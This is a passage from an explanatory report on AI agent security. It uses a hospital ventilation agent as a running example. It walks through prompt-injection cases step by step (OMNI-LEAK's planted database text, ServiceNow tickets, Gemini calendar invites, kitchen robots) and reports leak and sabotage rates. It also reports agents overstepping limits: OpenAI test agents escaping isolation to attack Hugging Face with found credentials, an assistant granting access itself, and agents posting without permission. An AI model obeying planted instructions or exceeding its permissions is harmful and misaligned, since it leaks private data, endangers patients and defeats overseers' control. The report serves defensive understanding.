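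Willison's list includes earlier leaks, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a working product. Ravia claims more narrowly that previous attacks required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious page or severely limited which data could leave.

### Cases from 2026

A year later Copilot had a similar problem. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs that the security company Varonis found in Copilot's enterprise search. One click on an attacker's link to a genuine microsoft.com address could expose the victim's e-mails, calendar entries and indexed files. Programs that block suspicious links were unlikely to stop this one, because the address belonged to Microsoft. Microsoft's notice of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information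 Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw critical and records that the company had fully mitigated it and knew of no exploitation. SearchLeak needed a click, unlike EchoLeak, but researchers had found another way to extract data from Copilot after Microsoft closed the channels that EchoLeak used.

Researchers staged both of those attacks, but Alibaba Cloud used the technique on real agents, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). To counter abuse, the company sent AI agents prompts meant to extract local data and the agents' operating instructions. It has said it will stop. A hospital that trusts all content from its established suppliers' systems would have no protection if one of them did this.

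### How data crosses between agents

Splitting an agent into several, each with its own permissions, may not remove any of the three conditions if the agents can communicate. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes an example in ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for support requests. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni wrote a sentence in a support ticket asking any AI agent that read it to e-mail him data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read the ticket used other agents that could look up records and send e-mail. ServiceNow told him the system was operating "as designed". It warned customers and updated its documentation, but left communication between agents switched on by default.

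*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leak in an invented personnel system. An orchestrator, an agent that divides up a request and delegates the parts, worked with one agent that queried a database and another that sent e-mail. The database had a public table, which included each employee's department, and a private one with Social Security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only for users who had permission. The attacker did not, so asking the agents directly would not have revealed the numbers.

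The attacker instead wrote instructions in the public table, where a department's name should be. The attack then went as follows:

1. An authorised employee asked a harmless question, such as which department a colleague worked in.
2. The database agent read the planted text and used the employee's permission to fetch all the Social Security numbers.
3. It returned the numbers to the orchestrator with an instruction to send them to an outside address.
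4. The orchestrator passed this on to the e-mail agent, which sent the message.

The access control worked correctly throughout, because the person using the system did have permission to see the numbers.

Naik and colleagues wrote two versions of each of ten attacks, one for an attacker who knew the database's layout and one for an attacker who didn't. They ran each model a total of 3,000 times across databases of three sizes. The table shows the average number of questions needed for one successful theft from the medium database, which had 20 rows in each table.

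| Model running all the agents | Attacker knew the layout | Attacker did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 20 |
| o4-mini | No thefts | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

Hiding the layout gave little protection. The size of the database made no consistent difference, although o4-mini leaked the smallest one in 1 of 500 attempts.

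A resistant orchestrator could not make up for a weak agent below it. When Claude Sonnet 4 ran the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other two agents, attacks succeeded about once every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction in its report, so the suspicious wording never reached Claude.

Claude's resistance also depended on the channel. In a version without the e-mail agent, the attacker's instructions said to copy the private numbers into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked them in about one in ten questions when the attacker knew the layout. Naik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model to be wary of suspicious e-mail addresses, though they call this only a hypothesis. An owner who tests an agent with e-mail attacks may learn little about the other channels.

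These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The attacks were also fixed texts, which generally succeed less often than attacks that adapt. Naik and colleagues warn that even one success in 500 questions could expose a 100-person company's data within five days. That would be true if each employee asked one question a day, always had permission to see the private data, and always brought up the planted text. Many real questions wouldn't meet all of those conditions, so the leak would probably take longer. The researchers recommend checking data when it enters the database and monitoring every message between agents.

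### Disclosure without a thief

An agent can leak data even when nobody is trying to steal it. These accidents don't require all three of Willison's conditions, because no attacker has to give the agent instructions or receive what it sends.

An agent can leak private data by searching too broadly. Many organisations have files that all staff could open but few would find, such as a list of salaries in an old shared folder. An agent searches everything its login can open, so it may quote the list in reply to an unrelated question. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites a SailPoint survey in which 33 per cent of respondents said agents had accessed inappropriate data. SailPoint sells access-control software, so it has an interest in the result.

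An agent with memory can repeat a private fact to the wrong person. If the hospital agent notes that a room is closed because a named patient has an infection, it might repeat the reason weeks later to a contractor asking when he can start work. Logs can also expose private data, because developers often record the agent's full context to trace faults. Technicians who read the logs can then see e-mails and records they have no right to see, and the copy of an e-mail stays in the log even after the original is deleted.

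A hospital that rents its model also sends the context to an outside provider on every pass of the agent loop. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, summarises a test by Dragos, an industrial security company. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and fake login details that would alert the researchers if anyone used them. Third parties visited the addresses and tried the logins. Dragos reported evidence of break-ins at providers, and of unauthorised access by companies in inference marketplaces, which pass customers' prompts to other firms that run the models. The newsletter gives no rate for these leaks and names no services, so a hospital can't use it to tell which providers to avoid.

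OpenAI's research agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites, as The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026) reports. According to AI Central's *The Tireless Threat*, OpenAI can't notify the people affected because it can't match the images to their accounts.

An agent can cause a disclosure without handling the data itself. ITPro reports that a Meta employee used an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed its advice, which exposed large amounts of data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but told *The Guardian* that "no user data was mishandled".

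Blocking untrusted content would not have helped with these accidents. Narrowing search permissions, keeping notes and logs for less time, and choosing a provider carefully would reduce most of them, though not the kind that happened at Meta.

### Why engineering data stays valuable

A hospital can change a stolen password in minutes, but it may keep the same ductwork, control network and controller programs for years. CISA therefore asks operators to protect the documents that describe these systems.

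A network diagram shows an attacker which machines connect the office to the controllers and where the defences are. An asset list gives the make and software version of each device, so an attacker can look up known flaws or buy the same model to practise on. BagheeraAltered reports a warning from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that many connected systems run on outdated equipment that can't receive conventional security updates. A stolen list's entry for such a device remains useful until the owner replaces the hardware.

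Control logic, the program that a PLC runs, may be the most revealing. It shows which reading sets off an alarm, which fan starts when another fails and how long the controller waits before it reacts. Many controllers don't check who sent a command, so an intruder who has reached the control network mainly needs to know which command would do harm without being noticed, and the control logic can reveal that.

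The hospital agent makes this information easier to collect. Work orders name the controllers, e-mails mention which alarms are out of service, and the sensor history shows how fast the pressure in an isolation room drops when a fan stops. Someone with access to one of these sources would learn only part of this, but the agent could combine them in one answer.

### Testing the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule based partly on Willison's three conditions. It applies until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, meaning a period of work that begins with an empty context, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties:

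- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent "changes state" when it alters anything outside itself, such as a file, a booking or a setpoint, so the rule addresses sabotage as well as theft. The hospital agent has all three properties, so under the rule it would need human approval or another reliable check.

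Meta gives straightforward examples. A travel assistant that browses the web and knows the customer's details must ask before it books anything. A research agent may visit any site if it has no private data beyond the request. A programming agent may change internal systems if it reads only material from trusted authors. In less clear cases, an owner can easily miscount how many of the properties an agent has.

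In EchoLeak, Copilot read outside e-mail (A) and private files (B) but couldn't send messages (C), so an administrator might have counted only A and B. The browser supplied C by loading images automatically. OMNI-LEAK shows a different mistake, checking each agent separately. The database agent had A and B, and the e-mail agent could send messages but had no access to the database. Each could pass its own check, although together they had all three properties. The owner has to count the properties across every agent that can pass data to another.

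It is also difficult to decide which inputs are trustworthy. Meta suggests that an e-mail agent could avoid untrustworthy input (A) by reading messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The hospital could likewise limit its agent to approved contractors, but that would not have blocked the malicious work order, which came from an approved contractor's real account.

If the hospital removes all personal data from the agent and leaves it only the work orders and the airflow controls, a stranger can still cut the airflow to an isolation room. A hospital that thinks of B as private data would count only A and C. Meta's wording includes "sensitive systems", so a careful reader would count the building management system under B and reject the design. A hurried reader could easily miss this, especially since the diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every combination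 of two properties "Safe".

An agent can also do damage while satisfying the rule on any reading. A version of the hospital agent could read work orders and sensor data but only answer staff in plain text. It would have A and B, but no way to change anything or contact anyone outside. A planted paragraph could make it report that an isolation room is ready when the pressure there is wrong, and a nurse could then move an infectious patient in. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers, which it classes among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection. That description fits a shopping assistant, but a false answer in a hospital can injure someone.

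Meta says its Agents Rule of Two does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that processes no untrusted input, but can access sensitive systems and change them, could therefore still do harm by acting on a faulty occupancy sensor's reading.

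## Excess permissions, misuse of an agent's authority, and agent identity

When the hospital agent sends a new setpoint, the building management system checks whether the agent's login has permission to change setpoints. The check passes because the hospital gave the agent that permission. The login is the same whether the request started with an engineer, a nurse or a stranger who added a paragraph to a work order. An agent that acts for the stranger is called a confused deputy.

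### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term comes from Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to that folder, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had valid permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

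Hardy argues that no line of the compiler's code was wrong. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and it could not indicate which it was using. Tymshare's programmers added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits a program to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file could not give it one for that file. Hardy worked for Key Logic, which built an operating system on this principle, so he was also arguing for his employer's product.

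Semgrep, a security vendor, proposes capabilities for AI agents in its blog post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026). In the hospital, when a nurse complains about a treatment room, the agent could receive a capability for that room's airflow only. It then couldn't change the isolation room's airflow, even if a work order mentioned that room. But a language model chooses which capability to use based on the text in its context, whereas Hardy's compiler could have followed fixed rules for each output. If the agent holds several capabilities at once, planted text can still influence which one it uses.

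### The procurement agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a confused deputy in an invented company:

1. The company deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, at the start.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and accept its actions without checking them.
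3. An attacker compromises a tool that the company considers low-risk and has connected to the agent.
4. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do.
5. The log shows a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do. No alert goes off, and the company discovers the fraud late.

The attacker did not need a login to the financial systems. The company had judged the tool only by its own functions, without considering what the agent using it could do. Similarly, a program that looks up part numbers can become a security risk when a hospital connects it to an agent that can change the ventilation.

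### Four faults in how agents hold permissions

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the permissions it needs for its task, and only for as long as it needs them. Agent owners violate this principle in several ways that require different fixes.

Many agents have too much access from the start. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the examples of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings and an e-mail assistant that can write to any inbox. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes people running agents on their own computers under their own accounts, which lets the agent do everything the user can. Broad access is convenient because a missing permission would stop the agent, and unnecessary permissions cause no visible trouble.

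Permissions also accumulate. The hospital might let its agent unlock a plant room for one repair and forget to withdraw the permission. Even an unchanged permission can become more dangerous. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities grow while its authorisation stays the same. For example, if an agent could only draft orders and the hospital gives it a tool for sending them, its existing access to supplier accounts becomes much riskier.

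An approval can outlast the reason for it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent receives broad access at startup and keeps relying on that initial approval. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can then use account functions that should require a new check for each request. At the hospital, an approval to raise the airflow until Tuesday's filter delivery might still work on Friday.

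Someone else may also hold the agent's credentials. An API key, a fixed code that one program sends to another to get access, works for anyone who has a copy. NIST reports that developers often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. If several agents share one key, the owner can't tell which agent used it or cancel one agent's access without cutting off the others.

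In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity tests. According to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cited by Biometric Update, about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation set up a channel to communicate. Around 700 joined the attack. They found working Hugging Face credentials, shared access information and exploited flaws to reach systems and data outside the test. Limiting the permissions OpenAI gave its agents would not have revoked the credentials they found.

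### Why the log looks normal

An audit log usually records a login, an action and a time. If an agent changes a setpoint for an engineer, the log contains the agent's name instead of hers. Biometric Update's opinion article *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* points out that there may then be no record of who wanted the change or who, if anyone, approved it.

This gets worse when a request passes through several agents. Suppose a nurse writes to a help-desk agent, which passes the job to a maintenance agent, which asks a third agent to adjust the airflow. The building management system records only the third agent. To trace the request back to the nurse, an investigator has to match entries in separate logs, which is difficult because each agent may have handled other requests in the same minute. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents may start secondary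 tasks or create sub-agents that operators don't see, and that agents' logs are long and repetitive.

Intrusion detection software can also miss this kind of misuse, because it usually learns what normal behaviour looks like and raises an alert when something differs. If an attacker approves payments through the procurement agent, the activity may look normal because the agent's account approves payments every day.

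### Compromised tools and connectors

An attacker can publish a lookalike tool or alter one that the hospital already uses. Either way, the attacker can steal whatever the agent sends to the tool, which might include room numbers and staff names, without hijacking the agent. The tool can also return planted instructions that hijack the agent to get data the tool is never sent.

A misleading tool description can do harm before the agent runs the tool. If one parts catalogue has a plain description and another is falsely described as mandatory for every hospital order, the model may pick the second. The owner may not notice, because both return plausible part numbers.

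The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a register of approved tools and versions, which the owner checks regularly. Agents should be unable to use anything else. The agencies also ask owners to:

- confirm where each component came from and obtain a list of the software inside it
- rewrite tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language
- check what tools return for malicious instructions
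- log which tools an agent used and what they returned.

A register works best for software that the hospital runs itself, because its technicians can compare each copy with the approved version. Many connectors run on a supplier's server, where the supplier or an intruder can change the program without changing its name or version number. For these, the hospital has to rely on limiting what its agent can do after a tool has misled it.

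### How a request can carry its own limits

The agencies recommend giving every agent a separate cryptographic identity. The agent's software holds a private key, which is a secret number, and other systems hold the matching public key. When the agent connects, it signs a new message with the private key, and the other system verifies the signature with the public key. The private key never leaves the machine, so nobody can copy it from the network.

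The hospital keeps a register of its agents and their keys, refuses any key that isn't listed, and regularly compares the register with the agents that are running. The comparison exposes identities left behind by retired agents. The Australian Signals Directorate also wants agents to prove that they are running unmodified code. This check can reveal tampering with the software, but not prompt injection, which changes only the text the model reads.

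The agent's identity should not by itself permit any action. For that, the agent obtains a token, a signed digital pass that states what its holder may do and when the pass expires. In the hospital, a request could work like this:

1. A nurse signs in and reports that treatment room 4 is stuffy.
2. The agent reads the sensor data and asks an authorisation server for permission to raise the airflow in room 4. The server is ordinary software that applies the hospital's written rules.
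3. The server checks what the agent may do, what the nurse may request and what this task requires.
4. It issues a token that names the agent, the nurse, room 4 and the permitted change, and that expires after ten minutes.
5. A gateway in front of the building management system compares the agent's command with the token, confirms that the agent holds the right private key and accepts the command once. It records both the agent and the nurse.

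The opinion article in Biometric Update describes a similar design for office software. If the connection fails after the system has accepted a request, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A different request needs a new confirmation from the user. That confirmation is not evidence of the user's approval if the agent can give it itself.

The server permits an action only if the agent is allowed to do it, the requesting user is allowed to ask for it and the task needs it. A conventional login check covers only what the agent is allowed to do.

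The agencies' scenario of an agent that installs software updates shows the value of *U*. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group tells the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Checking the insider's rights would have prevented the deletion.

*U* can be hard to define. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, guidance for the company's cloud customers, states that an agent acting for a user must stay within that user's permissions. If the hospital applied this literally, the agent could do nothing about the nurse's stuffy room, because she has no login for the airflow controls. The hospital needs separate rules about what staff may request. These might let a nurse ask for more air in her ward's treatment rooms but never for less air in an isolation room. AWS also describes agents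 triggered by a schedule, an alarm or another agent. Without a user there is no *U*, so the limits on the agent and the task have to be tighter.

Checking the user's rights also fails when the user is allowed to do what the attacker wants. In the database attack that Naik and colleagues tested, the employee had permission to read the stolen numbers. Similarly, suppose an engineer who is allowed to lower the airflow in isolation rooms asks whether a filter has arrived, and the agent reads the malicious work order. The planted change is within both *A* and *U*. Only *T* can stop it, since answering a question about a filter doesn't require a new setpoint. The server therefore has to take the task from the engineer's own request, because the work order can also influence the agent's account of the task.

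An agent must not be able to change its own permissions. An opinion article describes a first-hand test of an assistant that could only file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and a deadline was near, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant access directly, although nobody had told it to. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents pass authority to other agents only with an expiry time and a record of each grant.

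### Standards for agent identity

Developers can already build much of this with existing standards. The table lists some that NIST and the opinion article in Biometric Update recommend or discuss.

| Standard | What it could do for the hospital |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity |
| OAuth 2.0 | Issue tokens instead of sharing passwords |
| OAuth Token Exchange | Record both the agent and the nurse in a token |
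| Rich Authorization Requests | Limit a token to one action on one room |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) | Make a stolen token useless without the agent's private key |
| AuthZEN | Give the gateway a common way to request a permission decision |
| Transaction Tokens (in development) | Carry the original request through a chain of agents, narrowing the permissions as agents delegate |

None of these standards decides what the nurse may request. The hospital has to write that rule itself.

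In September 2026, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), the guidelines cover token lifetimes, cancellation, the reuse of stolen tokens and the keys that sign them. NIST cites an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 e-mails from one government agency. Short lifetimes offer little protection against a thief who has the signing key and can keep making new tokens.

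NIST's work on agents themselves is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for views on a possible demonstration project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They planned to start with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses too, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins such a project. More respondents wanted to extend existing standards than to replace them.

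*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own accountable identity, minimal and temporary access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, deterministic access decisions and a separation between policy and the agent's own choices. It acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, offers a summary of the comments received and invites more. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US federal agencies must now use for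 AI.) The NCCoE has yet to release the demonstration and the practical guide.

The standards are weakest where an agent deals with another organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* describes how Amazon blocked Muse, a Meta agent that shopped on its site, saying that Muse didn't identify itself as an agent and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta replied that the details go into secure storage that the model never reads. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a line of text in each request, but any program could copy that line. The article reports that no protocol for proving an agent's identity across organisations has been widely adopted, although drafts exist and the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, has published a white paper. In a March 2026 response to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation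 (2026) described the identity systems that agents depend on as "still maturing". The hospital's parts supplier may therefore have no standard way to confirm that an order came from the hospital's agent, or that the hospital had authorised it.

### Least privilege in the hospital

Least privilege would remove much of the hospital agent's power. The table compares permissions the hospital might grant for convenience with narrower ones that still let the agent do its work.

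| Task | Convenient permission | Narrower permission | Misuse that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read fault reports | All staff mailboxes | Read one facilities mailbox | Leaking what that mailbox contains |
| Order parts | The whole purchasing account | Approved suppliers, with a spending limit | Unnecessary orders; private data in the notes |
| Check whether a room is in use | Full occupancy history | Current status of the room in question | Revealing that one room is empty |
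| Correct the airflow | Every setpoint in the building | One room, within a set range, until the repair | The worst setting in that range |

With the narrower permissions, an attacker who hijacks the agent during a repair in treatment room 4 can't reach the isolation room. But if the repair is in the isolation room, the agent may need permission to lower the airflow there while a technician changes the filter. An attacker could use that permission at the wrong time. Least privilege can't prevent this, because the harmful command and the useful one require the same permission.

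The hospital also has to know what access a task needs before it can set the minimum permissions. It can list the steps for changing a filter. But if someone complains that a room feels stuffy, the cause might be a filter, a fan, a faulty sensor or a propped-open door, and each requires different access. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. The hospital agent, for example, could combine work orders with sensor readings.

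The hospital could grant every permission that any cause of a fault might require, but that would bring back the excess access it was trying to remove. Or it could start the agent with read-only access and add permissions as the agent narrows down the cause. A rule or a person would then have to decide whether each new request is justified, and the agent may base its request on a work order that an attacker wrote. For faults that the hospital can't describe in advance, it may be safer for the agent to report its findings and leave the change to an engineer.

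## How an agent's command becomes physical damage

An agent can hurt someone through a control system only if it sends a harmful command, the controller accepts it, the physical process responds, and the resulting condition lasts long enough to cause injury. Most of the prompt-injection tests described earlier stop when the agent makes the harmful tool call, so their success rates measure how often agents send harmful commands, not how often equipment moves.

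### The isolation room

A hospital keeps the air pressure in an isolation room slightly below that in the corridor. A supply fan brings air into the room, and an extract fan removes it faster. When someone opens the door, air flows in rather than out, so the patient's germs are less likely to reach the corridor.

Suppose the malicious work order tells the hospital agent to slow the extract fan:

1. The agent sends the command. The model requests a lower extract setpoint, and the scaffolding passes the request to the building management system. This fails if the model ignores the planted paragraph or if the agent's login doesn't cover that room.
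2. The controller accepts the command. The building management system writes the new setpoint into the ventilation controller's memory, and the controller confirms it. The confirmation proves only that the controller has stored a number. A schedule might overwrite it a minute later, or an engineer might be running the fan by hand.
3. The process responds. The fan slows, less air leaves the room, and the pressure rises towards that of the corridor. If another control loop manages the pressure, it may reduce the supply of air to match, and the difference will hold.
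4. The harmful condition lasts. The pressure difference stays too small while an infectious patient is in the room. If an alarm brings an engineer within a minute, little air may escape. If nobody notices overnight, air can escape every time someone opens the door.

Even then, nobody may fall ill. That depends on the infection, on who is in the corridor and on how long they stay there.

Each event leaves its own evidence. The agent's log shows that it sent the command, and reading the setpoint back from the controller shows whether it was stored. An airflow sensor shows whether the fan slowed. Only a record of the pressure over time shows how long the room was unsafe. An engineer therefore can't tell from the agent's log whether the patient's air reached the corridor, or from a normal pressure reading in the morning whether the room was unsafe overnight.

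The chance of lasting harm is the chance that the agent sends the command, multiplied by the chance of each later event given the one before. A hospital can reduce the risk by making any of these events less likely. Published experiments cover different parts of the sequence, but none has tested the whole sequence, from planted text to a real injury.

### Google's assistant in an apartment

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that planted text could make an AI assistant operate physical equipment. Google's Gemini assistant could read its user's calendar and control household devices through Google Home, the company's system for connected appliances. The researchers put instructions for Gemini in the titles of calendar invitations and sent the invitations to their own accounts. Gemini read the titles when the user asked about upcoming events, then operated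 a device when the user thanked it. In separate demonstrations, it switched on a boiler, turned on the lights and opened the windows.

WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the same demonstrations in an apartment in Tel Aviv, but reports that the shutters on four windows rolled up, while the paper reports that windows opened. The difference matters for security because an intruder could enter through an open window. According to WIRED, the researchers believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

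Google had tried to prevent one part of Gemini from misusing another by letting only the orchestrator start the home agent. But the calendar agent passed its output, including the planted title, to the orchestrator, which was allowed to use both agents.

The demonstrations ended with the devices' physical response. Nobody entered through the windows, and the researchers could close them again. The devices were also easy targets, because nothing in the apartment was acting to keep the boiler off or the windows shut. A ventilation controller may counteract such a change.

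The attack also depended on the invitation reaching the calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Andy Wen, a security director at Google, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default setting. The researchers replied that they had also carried out some of their 14 attacks through e-mail subjects and document titles. But the home-device attacks in the paper all used calendar invitations, so this reply only partly answers Wen's objection. Nassi and colleagues also argue that most people keep permissive settings and that some attackers, such as a former friend, would already be known senders. Their videos show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work against ordinary users.

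The researchers reported the problem to Google on 22 February 2025. Google's full statement, on the website where Nassi, Cohen and Yair describe the work, lists several changes:

- Gemini asks for the user's explicit approval before potentially risky operations, including control of devices.
- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in the content Gemini reads.
- Gemini detects and removes more suspicious links.

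Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations to check these defences, but its statement gives no success rates. Wen told WIRED that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published while the company was making the changes, also describes the approvals, but its example is deleting a calendar event. The later statement is therefore better evidence that the approvals cover household devices.

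Nassi and colleagues estimated that a combination of defences would lower the risk of the window attack from critical to medium. They based this on their judgement of how much skill, equipment and time an attacker would then need, and did not run new attacks to test it. Google has continued to revise its defences since then. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes fixed rules on approvals and on which tools Gemini may use in sequence. Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model.

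### Robots in a simulated kitchen

A robot can break things that no later command can repair. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested prompt injection on robots controlled by GPT-4o-mini in a simulated kitchen. The robots had ordinary jobs, such as putting food in the fridge. The attacker's text appeared either in the task itself or in what the robot observed, as if someone had left a printed notice on the counter. They tried several wordings, usually with five runs per condition, for a total of 252 runs.

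One harmful goal was to break a mug and an egg. The other required four steps in order, ending with a knife shut inside a microwave. The table gives the average share of harmful actions that the robot completed, so 50 per cent could mean that it broke one of the two objects in every run.

| Wording of the planted text | Mug and egg, text in the room | Knife in microwave, text in the room | Knife in microwave, text in the task |
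|---|---|---|---|
| Posed as an urgent system order | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| Posed as a kitchen safety notice | 70% | 15% | 40% |
| Written like a robot command | 70% | 5% | 60% |

A request placed in the room to break the objects, with no reason given, succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. The model evidently had some resistance to instructions in its surroundings, but a plausible reason overcame much of it. The longer sequence was harder to trigger from a notice. This suggests that an attack on the hospital would be less reliable if it required changing several settings in the right order, but slowing one fan takes only one command.

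When the model attempted a harmful action, the simulator nearly always carried it out. The rates of attempted and completed actions differed by an average of only 2 percentage points. The researchers assumed that the system had no safety filters.

In one set of tests, the robot had to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge. It broke the mug in 19 of 20 runs, always before trying to put it away. When the planted text was worded as a safety notice, the robot often went back to work and stored the plate and the bowl, but it could no longer finish the job. Another planted text falsely reported that the fridge was leaking. In nine of ten runs, the robot then did neither its own job nor what the attacker wanted. An attacker who only wants a ventilation fault left unrepaired could benefit from a similar failure.

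In 10 of 80 runs with one robot, and 13 of 30 with two or three, the robots finished their assigned work and also did at least some of what the attacker wanted. Anyone checking only whether the food was in the fridge would have seen nothing wrong. Similarly, the hospital agent could order the filter and close the work order, but also slow the extract fan. A manager who reviews closed work orders would see a completed repair.

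An attack on one robot could also affect another. A single model call chose the actions of two robots, Alice and Bob, and the text about Alice came first. When the researchers planted a notice only in Alice's observations, Bob performed harmful actions in all five runs, but Alice performed none when the notice was only in Bob's. A repeat of the first test affected Bob in three of five runs, which shows how much results from five runs can vary. Giving each robot its own model call protected Bob from the standard notice, but a specially written one spread through the robots' shared memory and led Bob to break the egg in one of five runs.

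These results come from one small, older model. The researchers inserted the notice directly into the robots' observations. No camera had to read it, so they call their success rates an upper bound. The simulator did not model injury or fire, and it let a robot slice an egg it had already broken. The study shows how planted text can lead to harmful actions when nothing checks them, but its success rates don't show how often this would happen with real robots.

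### From access to lasting harm

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an AI agent, starting from a network connection, could get toward causing a lasting physical effect. The researchers told each agent to cause a harmful condition, such as overheating, whereas the hospital agent would be doing maintenance when a stranger misled it. The test is still useful here because it records separately whether a controller accepted a command, whether the process responded and whether the effect lasted.

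Five models attacked four commercial PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. Each PLC controlled four simulated processes: a single tank, a heater, a process that combined heating with a liquid level, and four connected tanks. Each model made three attempts at every combination of PLC and process, for 240 runs in total. The agent had up to an hour and 100 actions per run. It knew the PLC's network address and received readings from the process, but had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which stored values mattered. Zhou and colleagues judged the outcome from independent records of the network traffic and the process rather than from the agent's own claims.

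| What the agent achieved | Runs out of 240 | Equivalent in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service on the network | 191 | Finding the ventilation controller |
| Read valid data | 142 | Reading the current setpoint |
| Changed any stored value | 141 | Changing any number in the controller |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 | Changing the extract fan's setpoint |
| Held an abnormal condition for 5 seconds | 115 | Briefly weakening the pressure difference |
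| Held the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 | Losing the pressure difference for long enough to matter |

The agents produced a lasting harmful condition in 75 runs, or 31.3 per cent. In 98 runs they failed before reading any valid data. In half of those runs they never found the PLC's service, and in the rest they found it but couldn't use it. Once an agent could read data, it almost always changed something relevant.

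In another 62 runs, the agent changed a relevant value without lasting effect. In 22 of them, the abnormal condition never lasted 5 seconds. In the other 40, it lasted at least that long, but the agent couldn't sustain the full harmful condition for 30 seconds. The controller kept running its own program during the attack and often counteracted the change. Some goals also required the agent to control several quantities at once. After a relevant change, agents succeeded in 25 of 34 runs with the single tank but in only 11 of 33 with the four connected tanks, where one tank had to be nearly full while another stayed about half full.

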